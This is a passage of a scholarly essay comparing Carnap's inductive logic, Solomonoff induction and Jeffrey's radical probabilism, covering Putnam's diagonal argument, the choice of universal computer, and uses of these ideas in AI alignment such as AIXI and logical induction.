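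loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

If a predictor has a weight of 1/1,000 in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss is at most ten bits more than the predictor's, even over a million outcomes. This bound holds for every sequence, not just on average.

Solomonoff later proved a related theorem about M. Whenever a computable random process generates the data, the expected squared errors of M's predictions add up to a finite total. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even places and random digits in the odd places. The probability M gives to the correct next digit approaches 1 for the digits of π and 1/2 for the random ones.

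### Alternation and universal laws

Carnap's function c* misses the alternating pattern in the sequence 010101… because it counts outcomes and ignores their order. After an even number of outcomes, there are as many 0s as 1s, so c* gives each a probability of 1/2. After an odd number, there is one more 0 than 1, so c* gives the 1 that comes next a probability slightly below 1/2. It therefore predicts the sequence slightly worse than a function that ignores the data and always assigns 1/2.

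We can give a weight of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 0" and the rest to c*. Because c* gives the first ten outcomes a probability of 1/2,772, conditioning on them raises the weight of "alternate" to about 0.74. After twenty outcomes it is above 0.999. Carnap would not have recommended c* here, since he did not require symmetry for positions in an order, but he had no finished system for ordered data.

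A sequence of nothing but 1s causes a different problem. Since c* gives n ones in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows, the law "always 1" has probability zero, however many 1s have been observed. Li proves that every function in Carnap's λ-γ family with λ above zero has this defect, which arises because the probability of an exception falls too slowly. Under c*, the next outcome breaks a run of n ones with probability 1/(n + 2), and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, so c* makes an eventual exception certain.

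Again, a small weight is enough to fix this. The last column of the table gives the probability of "always 1" when that hypothesis starts at 1/1,000 and c* has the remaining weight.

| Ones observed | Next outcome is 1, by c* alone | "Always 1", by c* alone | "Always 1", in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 99,999 | 0.99999 | 0 | 0.99 |

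Carnap's defence was that people need the probabilities in the second column, not the third. An engineer wants to know whether the next bridge will stand, and c* gives any single case a probability near 1, which Carnap called the *instance confirmation* of the law. This defence is reasonable for anyone who only makes predictions, but scientists seem to believe some laws, and under c* that belief is irrational however much evidence they have.

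Li puts the Solomonoff prior into Carnap's framework, after rescaling it so that its probabilities sum to 1. He proves that "all ravens are black" has a positive probability under this prior as long as some computable world contains no exceptions. Its probability approaches 1 as favourable cases accumulate without end.

This is an advantage over c*, but it does not depend on computers. "Always 1" is a symmetrical hypothesis, since reordering the outcomes changes nothing, and in de Finetti's terms the mixture in the table gives some weight to a coin that always lands the same way. Hintikka and Zabell both found ways to confirm universal laws without programs. Li acknowledges their work but objects that a good inductive method must also take account of order. Alternation is therefore the better argument for Solomonoff, because no symmetrical prior can learn it.

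### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that adding more hypotheses to the mixture can never produce a computable predictor that learns everything a computer could generate. He wrote his argument in the mid-1950s as a criticism of Carnap, and it appeared in 1963 in a volume on Carnap's philosophy.

Putnam made two demands on an inductive method. It should eventually learn any computable pattern, because good scientists would, and it should itself be computable in at least a weak sense, because otherwise nobody could use it. A simplified proof that the demands conflict takes only a few lines:

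1. Take any computable predictor and work out its probabilities for the first outcome.
2. Write down whichever outcome is less probable, or 0 if they are equal.
3. Give the predictor that outcome as data, and repeat for the next one.

A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor therefore never learns the sequence, even though it is computable. For c*, this procedure produces 010101…, the same sequence as before. Adding the hypothesis "alternate" to the mixture lets it learn that sequence, but the new mixture is also computable, so the same procedure produces another sequence that it can't learn.

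Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they propose theories. He described a method that always accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far. This method will settle on the true computable hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. That condition is crucial, because if a computer program made all the proposals, the program and the method together would be another computable predictor, and the proof would apply to it.

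Carnap replied that his published functions did not assume any order among individuals, so the argument did not apply to them. Sterkenburg considers this a weak defence, because Carnap knew that inductive logic would eventually have to deal with order. Carnap also said he would consider only laws of "finite span", in which an outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. Putnam's example had been a law that puts red at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

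The finite-span reply is stronger than it looks. A program can list all the deterministic finite-span laws, so a computable mixture can learn them all, and the sequence that defeats it does not follow such a law. But anyone who saw red at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and nowhere in between, would soon think of primes. Putnam was right that a reconstruction of human reasoning should allow for such inferences.

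Carnap said he agreed with Putnam about theories. His own functions were for a simple observation language, and the language of theoretical science would need a new inductive logic. He had also written in 1950 that degrees of confirmation are not computable in general, so he never fully accepted the second demand.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how hard that new logic would be to build. Suppose that a language includes arithmetic, as scientific theories do, and that a probability function gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every falsehood 0. No formula of arithmetic can define this function, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The function is therefore much further from being computable than an ordinary incomputable one. Mercier and colleagues weaken the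 requirements by relying on what is provable instead of what is true. This allows functions that arithmetic can define but that are still not computable.

### Solomonoff and Levin's way out

Solomonoff recognized in 1964 that a mixture of all computable predictors is not computable. No program can list exactly these predictors, because no program can always tell whether another program will keep producing answers forever.

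Turing had dealt with a similar difficulty by allowing programs that never finish. A computer can list all programs if the list may include these, and a universal computer can run any of them. Levin's form of the Solomonoff prior, M, uses the same idea. Some programs write a few digits and then no more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). This bothered Solomonoff, who preferred to rescale the values. But allowing such programs lets a computer approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that produces x. M is a mixture of all the priors that a computer can approximate in this way, and is itself one of them. Putnam's construction does not work against it directly.

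Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter explains why this is not enough. A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the approximations to both numbers rise, the ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved that a computer cannot approximate M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a computer could do this, a program could use the approximation to generate a troublesome sequence. The program writes 1s until the approximation shows that another 1 has a probability above 1/2, which must happen eventually because "always 1" is a computable pattern. It then writes a 0, returns to 1s until their probability again exceeds 1/2, writes another 0, and continues in this way. M should learn the sequence because a program generates it, but M gives every inserted 0 a probability below 1/2.

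Solomonoff's prior can only be approximated, by a series that converges but gives no way to tell how close it is at any point. Anyone making a prediction has to stop at one of these approximations. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies. People can't follow the method if no program could make that decision.

In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that M's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He is right that approximations can be useful, but the theorem that M learns every computable pattern does not hold for any computable approximation to M. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal computer, so advice to approximate M rules out very little.

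His conclusion that the escape fails seems correct if escaping means meeting both of Putnam's demands, because M meets only the first. He also asks why, if computability no longer matters, anyone should prefer M to the plain mixture of all computable predictors, which learns the same patterns and has probabilities that sum to one.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

Advocates of Solomonoff induction usually present M as an ideal, not a usable method. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction essentially solves the problem of induction. They first argue that any inductive problem can be framed as predicting a sequence. M then keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the data, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised, and gives more weight to simpler ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Its predictions converge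 on the truth whenever the source of the data is computable. They add that M can confirm universal laws.

Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, claims more cautiously that Solomonoff's results "partially resolve" the old question of where a valid prior comes from. One distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. This approach assumes only that some program could generate the data or its probabilities, which is very modest compared with c*'s assumption that the order of the data is irrelevant.

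Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff has not justified Occam's razor. A predictor that favours short programs provably finds the truth, but the proof never uses that preference. It needs only a positive weight for every hypothesis. M's predictions would still converge if a 500-digit program were made a thousand times as probable as a 5-digit one. Sterkenburg also shows that the same class of priors results if a suitable biased process replaces the fair coin, and then a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone. Any predictor also defines a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences to which it assigns high probability, so every predictor favours simplicity by some standard.

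Some preference for hypotheses near the start of the list is unavoidable, because infinitely many positive weights cannot add up to 1 unless they eventually become tiny. An advocate can give this as an answer, but it does not determine which hypotheses come first. The loss bound provides a better answer. If a hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than someone who knew from the start that it was true, and if its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 1,000 bits. Favouring short programs therefore guarantees fast learning in a world that a short program describes. The bound does not establish whether the actual world is like that.

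## Where the three views part, and what alignment theorists take from them

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Solomonoff's prior, like Carnap's, rests on a choice made before any evidence comes in. Jeffrey thought such choices express opinions. He also disagreed with both men about learning, which for them always meant conditioning on evidence that is certain. AI alignment researchers have drawn on both sides of these disputes.

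### Carnap's choice of language

Carnap wrote in 1950 that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language as well as to evidence. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much can depend on the language. He called an object *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Suppose every emerald is either green or blue, and people have examined three before the date, all of them green. Those three are also grue. In a language with the word "green", c* gives a probability of 4/5 that a fourth emerald will be green. In a language with "grue" instead, it gives a probability of 4/5 that the fourth will be grue. If nobody examines the fourth emerald before the date, it is grue only if it is blue, so the same function and the same observations lead to opposite predictions. Requiring c* to treat individuals alike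 doesn't rule out either prediction, because it does so in both languages.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's approach makes this a practical question of which language to use for inductive reasoning. He distinguished purely descriptive words, such as "green", from words that also refer to a place or time, such as "grue". The distinction is sensible, and nobody can reason without choosing some concepts, but whether a word refers to a time depends on the language. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", with blue and green exchanged. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain what "green" means.

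Jeffrey said that some ways of dividing up cases seem natural because people already have opinions about which cases are equally probable. Some words may seem natural for the same reason. If people prefer "green" because they already expect emeralds to stay green, their choice of language expresses that expectation and cannot justify it.

### Solomonoff's choice of computer

Solomonoff's defenders have a theorem that seems to remove this kind of dependence. Let U and V be two universal computers. Some string of digits, called an interpreter, makes U behave like V from then on. If the interpreter has c digits, every program of n digits for V becomes a program of n + c digits for U. The length of the shortest program for a sequence, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*, is therefore at most c digits greater on U than on V. This is the *invariance theorem*. A similar result holds for the prior.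 A fair coin produces the interpreter with probability 2^(−c), so for every sequence x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

Measured by log loss, predictions based on U are never more than c bits worse in total than predictions based on V, however long the sequence. The reverse holds with another constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually treat the choice of computer as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal computers. One such theorem is that as a run of 1s grows longer, the probability of another 1 approaches 1.

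A small constant can still hide a large disagreement. Take any universal computer V and build U as follows. If the first digit on the tape is 0, U writes a thousand 1s and then 0s forever. If the first digit is 1, U treats the rest of the tape exactly as V would. U is universal, and its interpreter for V is a single digit, so c = 1. Suppose that V gives a run of a thousand 1s a probability of 1/1,000. U gives the same run a probability of

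1/2 + (1/2 × 1/1,000) = 0.5005,

and 0.5 of this comes from the hypothesis that 0s are about to start. After a thousand 1s, U therefore gives a 0 a probability of at least 0.999. This is grue in the form of a computer. If another 1 appears, U's predictions match V's from then on, and its total loss is exactly one bit greater, as the theorem allows.

Sterkenburg explains that it matters whether we choose the computers or the sequence first. If we fix two computers, the difference between the complexities they assign to a sequence, divided by its length, goes to zero as the sequence grows. But for any fixed sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing suitable computers. Anyone making a prediction is in the second situation, because they have finite data and must still choose a computer. Some pairs of computers even give predictions that never converge on certain infinite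 sequences.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of computer matters only for short sequences, and that we can avoid these by putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the new data. This helps once someone has fixed the computer. But for any finite body of knowledge, there is a universal computer like U whose switch comes just after that knowledge ends. Rathmanner and Hutter would no doubt call this computer unnatural, but they acknowledge that agreeing on a formal definition of a natural one is difficult.

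Choosing a computer amounts to choosing weights, so the question of which computer to use is the old question of how probable each hypothesis is before any evidence. In the example, replacing V with U has the same effect as giving the hypothesis "a thousand 1s, then 0s" a weight of 1/2 and halving all the other weights. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved a general result of this kind, which Sterkenburg extended. Every Solomonoff prior is a weighted mixture of all the priors that a computer can approximate from below, and every such mixture with computable, positive weights is the Solomonoff prior of some universal computer.

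Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses de Finetti's theorem to average over all the computers. Young proves that the average is always another Solomonoff prior, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that defenders of Solomonoff induction tend to answer worries about the choice of computer by appealing to convergence in the limit, and worries about incomputability by appealing to computable approximations. They cannot give both answers at once, because no computable approximation behaves like the Solomonoff prior in the limit.

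### Whether this leads back to personalism

Solomonoff came to accept the subjective element. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a "desirable and necessary feature" of his theory.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, put the observer's knowledge into the prior. They give the universal computer access to everything the observer already has, such as installed software, scientific data and the web, and call this the observer's *information vantage point*. A hypothesis has a high weight if a short program can produce it using this material. For example, someone who can download *Hamlet* needs only a short command to produce its full text.

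They prove that another predictor can have a much lower total loss only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. No short program can create such information. A predictor with next year's share prices written into it would have a much lower loss, but nobody has the information needed to write one.

This is the best defence of Solomonoff's method so far, because it does not need an absolute standard of simplicity. It also moves much closer to Jeffrey's view, since the prior now belongs to a particular observer. But Jeffrey allowed two people with the same information to start from different opinions, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues would give them the same prior, apart from a constant that depends on the underlying computer. They note that one can choose a computer that keeps the constants in their theorems small, but this is still a choice, and a version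 of their theorem also holds for a computer with a built-in switch.

Another of their examples shows that experience cannot settle the matter. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, although the 19¹⁶ possible rules that fit these observations are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Someone who weights all the rules equally therefore learns nothing, just like someone who weights all of Carnap's state-descriptions equally. The past success of simple rules does not help, because the same counting applies to the series of past problems and the next one. Any useful prior must therefore contain some preference that did not come from the data.

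An argument for privileging one computer would therefore have to come from somewhere else. Sterkenburg suspects that any such argument would really be an argument for particular assumptions about the world. Unless someone finds a better argument, Jeffrey seems to be right about the starting point. Solomonoff's position is still stricter than personalism, because it requires a positive weight for every computable hypothesis. This rules out the coherent person who was certain that every ball is white except the next one.

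### Whether evidence must be certain

Carnap wanted people to condition on a statement of all their evidence, and Solomonoff on a sequence of digits. Jeffrey gives the example of a listener who half-recognizes an actor's voice and has no such statement or sequence to condition on.

The usual argument for conditioning is about betting. Suppose a person thinks H is 60 per cent probable given E, but plans to become 80 per cent sure of H on learning E. A trader can buy a ticket from them for 60 cents that pays $1 if H is true, with the sale cancelled if E is false. If E is true, the trader sells the ticket back for 80 cents, and the person loses 20 cents. They lose nothing if E is false, but a small side bet on E can turn this into a certain loss. However, the trader has to know the plan in advance, and people often have no plan for how to react to a surprise. The argument does not show that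 they must condition when one comes.

Carnap's arrangement also accounts for how a fact scientists have known for years can support a new theory, as they often take it to. Conditioning on a fact changes nothing for someone already certain of it, so their current probabilities cannot show the support. An initial function can, because it gives the fact a probability well below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this solution to the philosopher Peter Brössel. The solution is a good reason to keep track of what supports what, but it applies only to evidence that people can put into a statement.

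### Solomonoff induction as a model of AI systems

Researchers still disagree about why neural networks do so well on data outside their training set. Some think training a network approximates Solomonoff induction. Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning is a practical way of searching for programs that explain the data, though Furman calls the post "far from finished research". It quotes Dan Selsam's reply when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him why unsupervised learning works. Selsam answered "Compression" and named Solomonoff induction as the "ideal intelligence".

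Young uses Solomonoff induction to set an upper limit on how well language models can predict text. Ordinary Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from many separate documents. In Young's version, training corresponds to conditioning the average over computers on all the documents, and the updated average predicts new text. Young claims that no method could predict it better, even with unlimited computing power.

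Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. For example, researchers have proved that a wide network with randomly chosen settings is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are similar to short programs in some ways, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this bias extends to all short programs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) approaches the subject through singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

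Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory explains any of this. He discusses a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and found that it mostly computed simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. He considers the finding interesting but argues that every predictor favours simplicity by some standard, so a resemblance to Solomonoff induction adds little. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which kinds of data suit the network's particular preference. His objection is convincing. The results about random parameters may well help explain why networks learn what they do, but that explanation doesn't need a universal prior.

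In alignment, Solomonoff induction appears most often as part of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that uses the Solomonoff prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Ebtekar and colleagues hope such models will help people identify safety risks before they occur. According to *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, researchers who study the foundations of rational agency often use AIXI as a negative example, while many leading machine-learning researchers have a higher opinion of it. A commenter on that piece estimates that AIXI's supporters are a tiny minority even among mathematically inclined alignment researchers. The commenter's main objection is that AIXI comes with whatever goal its designers want, so it cannot represent the risk that training produces a different goal.

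### Demski's use of Jeffrey

The alignment researcher Abram Demski used Jeffrey's ideas to criticize this picture of ideal reasoning in a 2020 post, *Radical Probabilism*. Much of the post is a dialogue between a "Dogmatic Probabilist" and a character called Richard Jeffrey. Demski invented most of the character's lines, and the arguments about computation and AI are Demski's own. The real Jeffrey did hold that evidence need not be certain and that people may change their minds without following a formula. He also rejected any sharp line between outside events and inner observations, which he called "inner-outer hocus pocus".

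Demski's main reason for giving up conditioning is that beliefs can change through thinking alone. Someone who wonders whether a large number is prime may do a rough calculation and become nearly certain without observing anything new. Standard probability theory can't represent this change, since it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Demski found no sign that Jeffrey had this problem in mind, and was amazed that Jeffrey had reached such similar conclusions without it.

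Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had already worked out a method for such cases in 2016. Their algorithm, *logical induction*, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a theorem prover slowly works through them. The probabilities serve as prices at which simulated traders bet, each using a strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast. The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm updates by looking for prices at which the traders' demands balance, rather than by conditioning. Its probabilities are only approximately coherent at any given time, whereas Jeffrey required full coherence.

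Demski next argues that the true world may lie outside the hypotheses a reasoner considers. Suppose someone thinks a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and finds these equally probable, when the coin is in fact fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are level, each hypothesis returns to probability 1/2, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. This keeps happening forever, so the person never settles on an opinion, even though they condition correctly every time. Logical induction prevents such swings, because a trader could exploit them by repeatedly buying at the low price and selling at the high one.

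Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair can repair the example. But Demski argues that no reasoner can include every possibility if the world contains other reasoners like it. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other perfectly, since each could use the prediction to choose a different move. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AIXI, which considers only environments that a computer can approximate from below and is not itself one of these. A world with a second AIXI in it may therefore not be among its hypotheses, in which case guarantees that assume the true world is among them would not apply.

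This argument is weaker against Solomonoff induction as a method of prediction. Demski acknowledges that the bound on its total log loss holds even when none of its hypotheses is true. He is unsure whether its probabilities for the hidden causes of the data would converge, and whether things it gave an 80 per cent probability would happen about 80 per cent of the time.

Demski also thinks that Solomonoff induction makes some kinds of teaching difficult. It receives digits one at a time, so a programmer who wants to correct how a system reasons can only add more data and hope that the system interprets it correctly. Through the Jeffrey character in the dialogue, Demski suggests letting the programmer directly raise or lower the probability of any statement, including abstract ones about how to think about a problem. The character adds that this may matter for AI safety.

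A commenter objected that a machine always has something certain to condition on, namely that its reasoning program received a particular message. The message may be wrong, but the machine can allow for that. Suppose that an alarm rings in 90 per cent of burglaries and on 10 per cent of other nights, and that a neighbour calls on 80 per cent of the nights when it rings and 20 per cent of the rest. The owner cannot be sure that the alarm rang, but can condition on the call itself. Its probability is

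0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

if there is a burglary, and 0.26 if there is not.

Demski agreed that one can present any change of belief as conditioning on some extra event, unless the change raises a probability from zero. But often a reasoner would have to work out the new probabilities by other means and then invent an event to fit them. The owner in the example knew beforehand how probable a call would be, but logical induction usually has no such event, because the new probabilities come from balancing the traders' demands. Demski added that a machine following the commenter's advice would need a model of its own senses and memory, which would make it even harder to include the true world among its hypotheses. The commenter found the point about missing hypotheses convincing, and Demski conceded that Jeffrey had never shown how to do without a boundary between the reasoner and the world.

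For a machine with digital inputs, the commenter's answer seems good enough for uncertain perception, the case that worried Jeffrey. A microphone delivers a definite string of digits, even if nobody can say what makes the voice sound like Gielgud's. The answer does not work for thinking, where no message arrives from outside. Conditioning would work there too if someone found a way for a computer to use it to revise its mathematical beliefs and do as well as logical induction, but Demski knew of no such method.
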